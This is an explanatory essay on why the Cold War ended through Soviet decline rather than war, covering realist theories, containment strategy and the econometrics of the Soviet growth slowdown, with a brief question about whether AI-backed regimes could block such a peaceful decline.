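# How the Cold War ended through Soviet decline rather than war, and whether AI would close that route

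## The two-power order and how it was expected to end

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that dominated world politics from about 1947 to the end of the 1980s. The two had been allies against Germany in the Second World War. Afterwards they armed against each other, led opposing alliances in Europe and backed opposite sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America, but they never went to war with each other. The Soviet Union ceased to exist at the end of 1991.

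Political scientists call this arrangement a bipolar order, an international system in which two states are far stronger than all the others. A multipolar order, like that of Europe before 1914, has several great powers of roughly comparable strength. The Soviet Union and its communist allies in Eastern Europe made up the Soviet bloc. They ran command economies, in which state planners, rather than prices, determined what firms produced and what inputs they received.

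A state is in relative decline when it grows more slowly than a rival, even if it gets richer every year. Its leaders can respond in several ways. One is preventive war, which a declining state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The Soviet leaders instead chose retrenchment, a deliberate reduction of foreign commitments and military effort.

The main dates are these:

- **1947.** On 12 March President Harry Truman promises American support to governments resisting communism (the Truman Doctrine). In June the United States offers aid to rebuild Europe (the Marshall Plan).
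- **1948–1949.** Soviet forces blockade West Berlin. The United States and its allies found NATO.
- **1955.** The Soviet Union and its allies sign the Warsaw Pact.
- **1962.** Soviet missiles in Cuba bring the two powers close to war.
- **Late 1960s to mid-1970s.** Tension eases in the period of détente, then returns.
- **March 1985.** Mikhail Gorbachev becomes leader of the Soviet Communist Party.
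- **December 1987.** Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan sign a treaty abolishing their land-based intermediate-range missiles.
- **7 December 1988.** Gorbachev announces large, unilateral troop cuts at the United Nations.
- **1989.** Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe. The Berlin Wall opens on 9 November.
- **October 1990.** Germany unites and stays in NATO.
- **August 1991.** Hardliners attempt a coup against Gorbachev and fail.
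- **25 December 1991.** The Soviet flag comes down over the Kremlin.

### Three events under one name

People often treat three events as one when they speak of the end of the Cold War. In *The End of the Cold War*, Thomas Blanton quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who dated it to midnight on 31 December 1991, when the Soviet Union "vanished from the map". Blanton objects that the Soviet flag came down six days earlier and, more importantly, that the two governments had stopped behaving like enemies well before then.

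The rivalry wound down between 1988 and 1990. Andrew Goodpaster, a retired NATO commander, called Gorbachev's troop cuts the most significant step since the founding of the alliance. The incoming administration of George H. W. Bush doubted this and spent months reviewing policy. By the Malta summit of December 1989, Bush was treating Gorbachev as a fellow statesman, and Gorbachev's spokesman told reporters that the two leaders had buried the Cold War at the bottom of the Mediterranean. Ten months later, the Soviet leadership accepted a united Germany inside NATO, which it had opposed for four decades.

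The Soviet bloc collapsed in 1989, largely through the efforts of East Europeans. In June the Polish trade-union movement Solidarity won all but one Senate seat, and in August one of its activists became prime minister. The Soviet state lasted until 1991.

None of these events had to lead to the next. In July 1989 Gorbachev told the Council of Europe that a "common European home" ruled out military force, even within an alliance. In Blanton's reading of the speech, Gorbachev pictured NATO and the Warsaw Pact coexisting intact. He was ending the rivalry with Washington but apparently expected to keep the bloc. His reasons for making peace therefore do not by themselves explain why Poland left the bloc, still less why the Soviet Union broke up.

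### Waltz: two powers keep the peace

Hardly anyone foresaw that the Cold War would end through Soviet decline rather than war. In spring 1988, months before Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, two leading American theorists published their expectations for the two-power order in the same issue of a history journal.

In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz (1988) began from anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. Each state must see to its own security, and whatever one does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. States become rivals even if none of them wants conquest. How often rivalry leads to a great war depends partly on the number of great powers, and Waltz thought two was the safest number.

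Waltz's reasons concern the mistakes that leaders make. Among several near-equal powers, each needs its allies too much to restrain them. When Austria-Hungary marched in 1914, Germany had to follow, because it would otherwise have stood alone in the middle of Europe. By contrast, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States opposed its two main allies and put Britain under heavy financial pressure, at no risk to itself. Leaders among several powers can also persuade themselves, as Hitler did, that their opponents will fail to unite. With two powers, there is no doubt about who threatens whom, and each responds quickly to the other's moves. The typical error is then overreaction, which wastes money on arms and may cause limited wars. Waltz thought this less bad than the miscalculations that lead to world wars. He added that the American and Soviet economies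 had little to do with each other, which gave the two countries less to quarrel about.

Waltz concluded that the Cold War was rooted in the structure of postwar politics and "will last as long as that structure endures". Whether this conditional forecast failed depends on which of the three events one takes as the end. Waltz was right if the Cold War ended in 1991, when the rivalry and the structure disappeared together, but wrong if it ended at Malta, when there were still two superpowers with enormous arsenals. His defenders can reply that Soviet power had shrunk so far by Malta that the structure was already disappearing. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, reports this as a common realist view, in which the Soviet Union recognised that it could no longer compete and sought the best terms available. That may be so, but it explains the end by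 what was happening inside the Soviet Union, and Waltz had deliberately left the internal qualities of states out of his theory.

The Cold War itself was also almost the only evidence that two powers are safer than several. In a 2000 book in the series *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, Dale Copeland pointed to three earlier bipolar contests, between Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. All three ended in major war when the two sides were about equal. Copeland argued against Waltz that the number of powers cannot explain why a bipolar system passes from peace to war, because that number stays fixed for as long as the system lasts.

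### Gilpin: shifts in power end in war

Robert Gilpin's *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988) explains how the international system changes, using an account he took from the Greek historian Thucydides. A hegemonic war decides which state leads the system and on what terms. In Gilpin's sequence, a dominant state first presides over a stable hierarchy. A second state then grows faster, usually because technology or trade has changed what power consists of. Other states ally with one or the other, and each side comes to see the other's gain as its own loss. Eventually a small crisis sets off a large war, and the winner reorders the system.

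Sparta shows how this works for a declining power. Spartan strength rested on farming and a land army. As navies and commerce came to matter more, Athens reorganised its society to profit from them. Sparta did not, because its dominant groups depended on slave labour and feared a revolt by the Helots, the enslaved population. Once the Spartans believed that Athens would keep gaining on them, the only question left was when to fight. They acted on this belief even though, as Gilpin notes, Athenian power may already have peaked by then.

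He counted three such wars in modern history: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation. He admitted that the theory cannot forecast when a hegemonic war will come or who will start it, and so yields no testable predictions.

### Why a declining power might strike first

Copeland argued that the states most likely to start such wars are militarily strong but declining, especially when their leaders think the decline will be deep and inevitable. A rising state has no good reason to attack while it is still rising, since it will win more easily if it waits. He argued that a declining state in a multipolar order needs a clear military lead before it dares to attack, but in a bipolar order it may attack when it is only equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker.

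In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy gives two reasons for this difference. With only two great powers, a declining state has less hope of finding strong allies to protect it later. It also has less to fear from third parties, who in a multipolar order could exploit the losses it would suffer even in a successful war.

In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 30% chance in ten years. War now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 points to it, and war in ten years is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. If its leaders are sure that war will come, they expect to do 20 points worse by waiting.

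The rival also expects 40 points from a war today, so both states would do better to settle on a division of 45 points to the declining state and 55 to the rival. But in ten years a war will be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 points to the rival. It will then refuse to leave the declining state more than 40 points, and may push it down to 20. The rival can promise today to respect the original division for good, and may mean it, but no higher authority can enforce the promise. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

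The example is simpler than any real decision because it gives no value to the ten years of peace and treats the forecast of decline as certain. Levy stresses that declining states often look for allies, build up arms or try to revive their economies instead of going to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them getting nuclear weapons. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". But Levy also cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 looks like an example.

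The type of government may also matter. Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), argued that preventive war had been the preferred response of declining authoritarian leaders and that no democracy had ever begun one. Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong but finds it plausible that they are more constrained. On either view, there was reason to worry about the Soviet Union of the 1980s, an authoritarian state that was the weaker of the two powers in a bipolar order and was losing ground.

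### What nuclear weapons changed

Now suppose both states in the example have nuclear forces that could survive a first attack. A state loses 1,000 points if its cities are destroyed, and a war has a 10% chance of leading to this. The expected loss is 100 points, so war now is worth 40 − 100 = −60 to the declining state, and war in ten years is worth −80. Fighting now is still 20 points better than fighting later, but both are worse than handing over the whole prize without a fight, which is worth zero. Attacking now would be better than giving up the prize only if the chance of nuclear retaliation were below 4%.

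Waltz argued that a country can sensibly attack in a conventional world if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if it thinks success is assured.

Nuclear weapons also make it safer for a declining state to wait. A state that relies on conventional forces has reason to fear attack when it falls behind its rival. In Waltz's view, a state that can retaliate after any first strike has enough weapons to deter attack, even if its rival has more. It can fall far behind in income and technology and remain safe from conquest, which removes much of the fear that drives preventive war.

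Gilpin was less confident. He thought a nation might still start a war for fear that its relative strength would diminish, or that an accident might cause one, and he named "a declining superpower" among the states that might one day grow desperate enough for nuclear blackmail. The arithmetic above does not rule out such desperate acts, because it assumes that the disputed prize is worth much less than survival, and rulers who expect to lose everything may disagree. Copeland also found that in each of the key crises of the early Cold War, the side that foresaw its own decline set off the dangerous phase. Preventive reasoning seems to have still made nuclear powers willing to risk war.

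The Soviet leaders of the late 1980s took no such risk. Nuclear weapons were one reason, but the leaders' own beliefs and choices also mattered. The stricter theories of shifting power left these out. Lebow remarks that such theories treat leaders as interchangeable, like electrons.

### The question about AI

The Soviet outcome depended on events inside the state. Soviet leaders saw that they were falling behind, tried reforms, lost control of the results and could then be replaced. Rulers with sufficiently capable AI might be able to block that sequence. An AI-entrenched power is a great power, of any ideology, whose rulers use AI to make their removal or replacement very unlikely.

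A power of this kind might still decline and give way as the Soviet Union did, or AI might supply the growth and the control that the Soviet leaders lacked. It might also supply only one of these. A government with both might never face pressure to retrench, leaving its rivals in something like the permanent contest that Waltz described. A government with only the control could keep falling behind while nobody inside could change its course. Its rulers would then face the deep and inevitable decline that Copeland thought most likely to end in war.

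## Containment and the expectation of Soviet decay, 1946–1985

Waltz left the internal conditions of states out of his theory, but American policy towards the Soviet Union had depended on those conditions for forty years. The policy, called containment, was to block Soviet expansion while waiting for the Soviet system to change or decay. George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, explained the reasoning in 1946 and 1947. He thought the West could prevail without a general war.

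### Why Kennan expected decay

Kennan's cable of February 1946, filed as *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State*, became known as the Long Telegram. Official Soviet doctrine held that hostile capitalist countries encircled the Soviet Union and might attack it. Kennan thought this was nonsense now that Germany and Japan had been defeated, and concluded that Soviet hostility came from inside the country. He argued that Russian rulers had always feared contact with the West because they sensed that their form of government was archaic and would compare badly with Western ones. Marxism gave the Bolsheviks a respectable justification for the same fear.

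The next year Kennan (1947), writing as "X", explained in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* why the system needed foreign enemies. The Communist Party claimed to be infallible, so it could not admit that any opposition had merit. At first it could blame opposition on the remaining capitalists at home and justify the dictatorship by the need to suppress them. After it got rid of the capitalists and announced that they were gone, it could justify keeping a secret police only by pointing to enemies abroad. Stalin was already defending the "organs of suppression" on these grounds in 1924. By the 1940s millions of people worked in a system of control that was unnecessary unless the country was under siege.

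If Kennan was right about this, American friendliness could not end the hostility, because American behaviour had not caused it. But he didn't think the Soviet leaders were bent on war. Under their doctrine, capitalism would fall sooner or later, so they had no timetable and could retreat from a strong opponent without panic. The West could therefore contain them by resisting steadily wherever they pushed. Kennan advised against threats and bluster, and wanted American demands framed so that Soviet leaders could comply without losing too much prestige.

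He gave several reasons for thinking that time would then work against the Soviet system:

- **Exhaustion.** Forced industrialisation and the war had left a population that was "physically and spiritually tired" and no longer believed in the official ideology. Kennan thought there was a limit beyond which even the cruelest dictatorship could not drive people.
- **A lopsided economy.** Planners had pushed metals and machinery far ahead of farming, housing and consumer goods. The country had no proper highway network, its construction was hasty, and its maintenance was poor.
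- **Succession.** Power had passed from one leader to another only once, from Lenin to Stalin. By Kennan's count that transfer took twelve years to consolidate and cost millions of lives. The next could go quietly, or rivals at the top could appeal for support to ordinary Party members, who had learned to obey but not to compromise.
- **Nothing beneath the Party.** The Party had destroyed every other independent organisation. If its own unity ever broke, Kennan wrote, the country might change overnight from one of the strongest societies to one of the weakest.

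Kennan argued that if the West could contain Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, frustration would push it towards "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He thought it a strong possibility that the Soviet system had begun to decay, but conceded that nobody could prove or disprove it.

The tired population and the succession crisis did not bring the Soviet system down on anything like Kennan's schedule. In 1962, fifteen years after 1947, Soviet missiles were on their way to Cuba. After Stalin died in 1953, his heirs shot one of their number, the police chief Lavrenty Beria, and fought over the leadership for several years, but the state survived. In 1964 they removed Nikita Khrushchev without bloodshed. Living standards also recovered from the war. Kennan's remark about how little lay beneath the Party holds up much better, because the state collapsed quickly once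 the Party had lost its hold.

### Lippmann's objection

Walter Lippmann, perhaps the best-known American journalist of the day, answered Kennan's "X" article in a series of newspaper columns. He agreed that only American power would stop Soviet expansion. But in *The Cold War* (1947, reprinted 1987) he called containment a "strategic monstrosity", because it could succeed only if the most optimistic prediction about the Soviet Union came true. He argued that a sound policy should prepare for the worst that is probable, and that Kennan's left no margin for bad luck or bad management.

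He also thought that Kennan had examined only one side. The Soviet system might perish if contained for fifteen years, but Lippmann doubted that the West could contain it for that long, and he expected the Americans to be frustrated long before the Russians were. Congress, he argued, would not give the State Department unlimited authority to apply force around the world, and if the Department had to ask each time, it would act too late. American military strength also lay in ships and aircraft, while containing the Soviet Union along its borders would require infantry.

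Meanwhile the Soviet leaders would choose where each contest took place. The United States would have to rely on weak client governments around the Soviet border, and Lippmann feared that one of these countries would eventually drag both powers into a war that neither could back out of. He proposed instead negotiating the withdrawal of the Soviet, American and British armies from continental Europe. Once the Red Army had gone home, its return would be an unmistakable invasion, which American air power could deter.

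Lippmann was wrong about American patience, as Congress funded containment for four decades. He was closer to right about the burdens, because the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam for the sort of client he had warned about. The National Interest's *Why Containment Can Stop the China Threat* concedes that the Cold War exposed America to great evils, as he foresaw, but argues that accepting them was right because it avoided greater ones. Nobody knows whether his own plan would have worked. It required Stalin to give up Eastern Europe in exchange for an American and British withdrawal, and it's hard to see why Stalin would have agreed.

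### Kennan's complaint about what followed

Kennan came to share some of this unease. Responsible Statecraft (2023), a magazine critical of American military interventions, notes that he regretted how quickly containment had led to militarisation. In his 1967 memoirs, he maintained that he had meant the political containment of a political threat.

Kennan's critics doubt that he had written anything so mild. RealClearHistory's *Kennan's Long Telegram* (2026) points to his statement that Soviet power was "highly sensitive to logic of force", and asks why a defensive alliance such as NATO was not a reasonable way to apply that logic. His 1947 article also recommended "counter-force" wherever the Soviet leaders encroached, without specifying what kind. But both texts discuss the health of American society at length, and the Long Telegram describes each domestic problem solved as a victory over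 Moscow. American Foreign Relations' *Containment* adds that Kennan's other speeches and reports of the 1940s sometimes differed significantly from the article. He probably wanted force to play a secondary role, but did not say so clearly enough to stop others from making it central.

### NSC 68: adding military pressure

The move came in April 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test, with the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). Its main author, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, was Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning. *NSC 68* kept much of Kennan's diagnosis, including the succession problem and the dependence on permanent crisis, and his hope that change would come mostly from forces inside Soviet society. But Nitze and his colleagues wanted the United States to "foster the seeds of destruction".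 They called containment "a policy of calculated and gradual coercion" and said it would be a bluff without superior military strength.

NSC 68 urged haste because it judged that, under existing policies, time favoured the Soviet Union. It put Soviet national output in 1949 at $65 billion and American output at $250 billion, but expected the gap to narrow because the Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output. It also expected the Soviet stock of atomic bombs to grow from 10–20 in mid-1950 to 200 by mid-1954. If about half reached their targets, 100 would fall on the United States. NSC 68 also held that Soviet weaknesses at home would remain largely hidden as long as the Soviet leaders kept winning abroad.

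The report considered carrying on as before, isolation and war, but favoured a rapid build-up of the non-communist world's strength. Some thought even this too passive. The Kirk Center's *Kennan, Lippmann, Burnham, and the Great Strategy Debate* recounts that James Burnham, a former intelligence officer, argued in 1952 for a policy he called "liberation". But when Hungarians rose against Soviet rule in 1956, the United States did not intervene.

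### Détente and NSDD 75

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was approaching nuclear parity, and the United States wanted to get out of Vietnam. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger turned to détente, a relaxation of tension through arms agreements, trade and regular summits. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms treaties in 1972. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to influence Soviet behavior abroad and mostly set aside the hope of changing the Soviet government at home. Congress was less willing to give up that hope, and in 1974 it tied normal trade to freer emigration. Little of détente was left after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

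Ronald Reagan's administration revived the aim of internal change in the Soviet Union. In January 1983 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75, the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983). Its first task was still to contain and over time reverse Soviet expansion. Another was to promote change towards a more pluralistic system in which the ruling elite gradually lost power. NSC 68 had a similar objective, but the directive made internal change one of three numbered tasks and attached practical measures to it. The United States would restrict military technology, keep up the cost of the war in Afghanistan, and favour East European governments that showed some independence. It would also avoid "unduly easing the burden" of Soviet choices about resources, to maintain the pressure for reform.

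Reagan's officials did not expect a collapse. They wanted to promote change "within the narrow limits available to us" and described the policy as long-term. They saw an opening in the succession to Brezhnev, who had died two months earlier, and proposed to offer the new leaders both penalties and rewards rather than take sides among them. The earlier *Draft NSSD 11-82* was bolder, and also called for "gradual democratization" and a fairer relationship between Russians and the other Soviet nationalities. The final directive did not include the nationalities in its three tasks, although the state broke up along national lines eight years later.

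### Three forecasts of collapse

A few people outside government committed themselves to a collapse and gave some idea of when it would come.

Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. He saw a bureaucracy that wanted only to preserve itself, an educated class too timid to reform it, and a resentful population. He expected a long war with China to bring down the regime. With the army tied down in the Far East, Eastern Europe would break from Soviet control, Germany would reunite and the non-Russian republics would secede. He predicted that the collapse would come between 1980 and 1985.

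The French demographer Emmanuel Todd relied on statistics. In *La chute finale* (1976) he noted that Soviet infant mortality had risen in the early 1970s, which almost never happens in an industrial country at peace, and that the authorities had then stopped publishing the figures. He took this as a sign of a failing economy and thought the better-off countries of Eastern Europe were the weak point of the bloc. He gave the system ten to thirty years. (Demographers later attributed some of the rise to better recording of infant deaths.)

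In an essay he drafted in 1980 and published in 1986, the American sociologist Randall Collins applied a general theory of empires to the Soviet Union. Russia had expanded from the edge of Europe, where it had enemies on few sides. Expansion had left it with long frontiers and enemies on most sides, and those enemies together had far more people and wealth. He expected the strain to make it lose Eastern Europe over the following decades and then to split the Soviet Union itself, with communist politicians in the republics leading the secessions.

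The war with China that Amalrik predicted never came, but the rest of his sequence was good, and he missed the date by only six years. Todd was right about where the bloc was weakest, and the end came fifteen years after his book. Collins best described who would carry out the break-up. None of them expected the main cause to be a Soviet leader who would loosen the controls himself while the state was still at peace and able to repress. These forecasts are also easy to overrate, because people remember them for coming true. Many others had predicted the fall of the Soviet government since 1917 and been wrong.

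### What a strategy of waiting assumes

A government that waits for a rival to decay assumes that its own side will decay more slowly. Kennan accepted this and argued that the outcome depended largely on whether the United States could manage its own problems. The National Security Council also warned in NSC 68 against permanently damaging the American economy while trying to reduce Soviet power. Soviet leaders were meanwhile waiting for capitalism to collapse, and in 1950 an outsider would have had trouble saying which government was right.

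The strategy also assumes that the rival does not gain strength in the meantime. Based on the output figures in NSC 68, the Soviet economy would have caught up with the American one after about 47 years, in 1996, if it had grown by 6% a year and the American by 3%. If both had grown by 3%, Soviet output would have stayed at about a quarter of American output. The success of waiting therefore depended on Soviet growth rates, which nobody in 1950 could know. The technology controls in NSDD 75 were an attempt to influence relative growth, as are today's American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. A rival can also become more dangerous even while its economy falls behind, as the Soviet Union did by building missiles through the 1970s.

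Finally, the rival must not start a war as it declines. This matters more the longer the wait. If the chance of a major war is 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one is 14% over Kennan's fifteen years and 34% over the 42 years from 1947 to 1989. Reagan's directive addressed this danger through deterrence, requiring American forces strong enough that Soviet leaders would see no possible gain in attacking.

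Kennan also thought the Soviet leaders would retreat calmly because they were sure of winning in the end. But he expected ten or fifteen years of frustration to wear that certainty away. Leaders who no longer believed time was on their side would have lost this reason to be patient, and his argument doesn't explain why they would still give way peacefully.

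## Why Soviet growth slowed, 1950–1985

Soviet leaders in the late 1950s had economic reasons to believe that time was on their side. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg 2014) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly predicted that Soviet output per head would overtake America's by about 1970. The Communist Party adopted the goal in its 1961 programme. In the United States, CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress about the prospect in 1959, and John F. Kennedy raised it in his presidential campaign the next year. In January 1964, the CIA announced that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the drop, and growth partly recovered, but it never returned to its 1950s pace.

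### The slowdown in figures

*The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) gives the following average growth rates, in per cent a year, taken from a survey by the economist Gur Ofer.

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
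| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and land does not explain. In 1970–75, combined inputs and output both grew by 3.7% a year, so productivity did not grow. After 1975, the Soviet Union got slightly less out of its inputs each year. Compounding the rates in the table shows that the capital stock (machines, buildings and equipment) grew almost eightfold between 1950 and 1975, while labour grew by about 45% and output rose to about three and a half times its 1950 level.

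The Soviet economy was still growing in 1985, but it had stopped catching up with the American one. Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* put Soviet output at about 40% of American output in 1955, 50% in 1965 and 60% in 1977. A slightly lower CIA estimate from 1984, reproduced by Trachtenberg, shows it falling from 58% in 1975 to 55% by the early 1980s, no higher than in 1970. Even when Soviet output was rising as a percentage of American output, the absolute gap widened, because an economy half the size of its rival has to grow twice as fast to add the same amount.

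Western growth also fell in the early 1970s. According to CIA figures, growth in the OECD, a group of rich market economies, dropped from 4.8% a year in 1966–70 to 3.1% in 1971–75. But it recovered to 4.0% in the late 1970s, while Soviet growth kept falling.

### How far to trust the figures

All of these numbers are Western reconstructions. The Soviet government claimed growth of 7.4% a year for 1950–80, but the rates in the table work out to 4.7% a year. Ofer reports that about two-thirds of the gap between official and Western figures comes from differences in definition, since the Soviet measure left out most services. Much of the rest was hidden inflation. When a factory brought out a new machine, statisticians entered it in their constant-price series at its high introductory price, which made a price rise look like a rise in output. Managers' pay also depended on results they reported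 themselves. In 1987 Vasily Selyunin and Grigory Khanin attacked false reporting and other faults of Soviet statistics in the Moscow journal *Novy Mir*.

Ofer doubts that the government kept a second, honest set of books, because planners needed the published figures to run the economy. Western economists therefore started from physical quantities such as tonnes of steel, which the planners had most reason to get right, and valued and added them up themselves.

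As the Soviet system fell apart, critics accused the CIA of having exaggerated too. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the agency had estimated the Soviet economy at about three times its real size. Aslund (2000) also argued that the economy was in far worse shape than people generally understood. Trachtenberg grants that the CIA may well have overestimated Soviet output, but he thinks the evidence for such a large error is weak, partly because a country that poor could never have built the Soviet armed forces. He also cites Angus Maddison, an authority on national accounts, who called the CIA's estimates of Soviet growth "the best documented and most reasonable estimates we have".

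Maddison was defending the growth rates, which are more reliable than the estimates of the economy's size. If the CIA overstated output by the same proportion every year, its growth rates would still be right. The CIA did revise its estimate of annual growth for 1951–55 down from 6.8% in a 1967 report to 5.5% in 1982 and 4.9% in 1990. But the 1990 series still falls from 5.5% in the late 1950s to 1.8% in the early 1980s. Someone who distrusts all the estimates of size can still accept that growth slowed by more than half.

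### Growth by adding inputs

Economists call growth extensive when it comes from using more labour and capital rather than from using them better. Ofer estimates that extra inputs accounted for about 80% of Soviet growth after the war, and all of it after 1970.

The supply of extra workers was running out. In 1980, 86.6% of Soviet people aged 15 to 64 were in the labour force, against 70.9% in the United States and 66.5% in the European OECD countries. The participation rate of Soviet women was the highest in the world. Once nearly everyone works, the labour force can grow only as fast as the population, and most population growth was in the Muslim republics, far from the main industrial regions.

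Capital was easier to add, but keeping up the pace meant investing a growing share of output. Suppose a country's capital stock is worth two years of output, 3% of it wears out each year, and planners want it to grow by 9% a year. They have to invest 12% of the capital stock each year, or 24% of output. If output grows by only 5% a year, then after ten years the capital stock is worth 2.9 years of output, and the same 9% growth takes 35% of output. The extra 11 percentage points have to come from consumption or defence.

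(These numbers are invented, but close to Soviet ones.) According to Ofer, investment levelled off at 27–29% of Soviet output from about 1960, a very high share by international standards, and the growth of capital eventually slowed. That explains part of the slowdown, but not why output grew by only 2.0% a year in 1980–85 while capital still grew by 6.3%. Economists have blamed poor innovation, a shortage of workers to use the machines, and investment in the wrong places.

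### Failing innovation

Most Western specialists on the Soviet economy blamed the slowdown on a failure of technology. They argued that central planning gave managers little reason to innovate, and that productivity growth fell as a result. Between the 1960s and 1980–85, output growth fell by 3.2 percentage points and productivity growth by 2.0 points. If these figures are right, weaker productivity growth accounts for more than 60% of the slowdown.

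William Easterly and Stanley Fischer pointed out that the institutions blamed for discouraging Soviet innovation dated from the 1930s and did not change around 1970. Those institutions therefore don't easily explain why decent productivity growth lasted for decades and then suddenly stopped.

Part of the answer, according to Ofer's survey, is that the same institutions can perform worse as the economy changes. Planners can manage a simple economy fairly well, but as products multiply, the information they need grows faster than the economy. A backward country can also raise productivity by borrowing foreign technology, but this gets harder once it has borrowed what is cheap and easy to copy. These are good reasons to expect a gradual decline, but they explain the abrupt fall after 1970 less well. Allen suspects that part of that fall came from the arms race, which moved engineers and scientists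 from civilian to military research.

Allen also doubts that managers were as hostile to innovation as the standard account claims. In the cement industry, productivity rose and engineers experimented in the plants with improvements such as better heat transfer and chimney design, though one industry is weak evidence about a whole economy. His stronger objection is that the productivity figures depend on an assumption about how easily capital can replace labour.

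### Too many machines for the workers

The economist Martin Weitzman challenged that assumption in 1970. The usual method of measuring productivity takes it for granted that a 1% rise in capital always adds the same percentage to output, however much capital there already is. Weitzman used a more general formula:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, each measured as a multiple of its starting value. The weight a is capital's initial weight in the formula. If a is 0.4, the first 1% of extra capital adds about 0.4% to output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Y = K^a × L^(1−a), the formula behind the usual method.

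Suppose that a = 0.4, labour stays constant and capital grows eightfold. If σ = 1, output is 8^0.4 = 2.30, a rise of 130%. If σ = 0.4, then ρ = −1.5, and the steps are:

- 8^−1.5 = 0.044
- 0.4 × 0.044 + 0.6 = 0.618
- 0.618^(−1/1.5) = 1.38

Output rises by only 38%. The table shows what happens on the way there, and adds a middle value of σ that matters below.

| Capital | Rise in output, σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
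|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| Four times | 33% | 62% | 74% |
| Eight times | 38% | 95% | 130% |
| Without limit | 41% | 363% | no ceiling |

With σ at 0.4, the first doubling of capital produces more than half of the output gain that adding capital alone can ever produce. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks towards zero as capital grows. This leaves only the labour term, and output cannot exceed 0.6^(−1/1.5) = 1.41. Similarly, in a workshop where every lathe needs an operator, new lathes raise output until each worker has one, and further lathes stand idle. The limit rises only if the workshop gets more labour, or something that can do the work of labour, as AI might.

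Weitzman estimated σ for the Soviet Union at 0.403. If that is right, the slowdown can be explained without a failure of innovation. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, repeated the exercise with data for 1950–87 and reached a similar answer. In their estimates, productivity grew at a roughly constant rate throughout, and growth slowed because each addition to capital yielded less. They noted that Japan and South Korea had also relied heavily on extensive growth, but the Soviet Union's low σ made its diminishing returns much more severe. But they also found that, after allowing for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world.

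Allen put Weitzman's formula into a simple growth model, using actual Soviet investment rates and population from 1928 and leaving out the war years. Simulated income per head grew fast and then slowed, and in 1989 it was within 10% of the real figure. There is also direct evidence of idle machinery. The share of first-shift factory jobs left unfilled rose from 1% in 1960 to 12.2% in 1985. A research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported in the 1970s that 10–12% of newly added capital stood unused for lack of workers.

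### An error in the estimate

In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), the economist Brendan Beare identified a mistake in Easterly and Fischer's statistics. He called it a simple error and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. Saul's lecture slides, *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (2017), set out the problem and the numbers.

Easterly and Fischer allowed productivity to grow at a different rate in each decade, but their equation made the level of productivity jump whenever the rate changed. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year in the 1950s and 2% a year in the 1960s. After ten years it should be about 10% above its starting point, and after eleven years about 12%. Their equation multiplies the new rate by all the years since 1950, which puts productivity 22% above its starting point in the eleventh year. No real economy behaves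 like this, so the equation could fit the data only with nearly equal rates for every decade. The finding that productivity growth had been constant probably came largely from the equation.

With the jumps removed, the estimate of σ rose from 0.37 to 0.75. Under the new estimate, productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to 1.35% in the 1960s, 0.6% in the 1970s and slightly below zero in the 1980s. This would again make falling productivity growth a main cause of the slowdown. It would also put the ceiling on output from extra capital too high for the Soviet Union to have come near it. But the margins of error were much larger than before, so 0.75 is also uncertain.

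Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism. They then let productivity growth change smoothly over time instead of in steps, and again found a low σ. According to Saul, however, this version also shows strongly declining productivity. A low σ therefore no longer explains the slowdown on its own, as it had when they found constant productivity growth.

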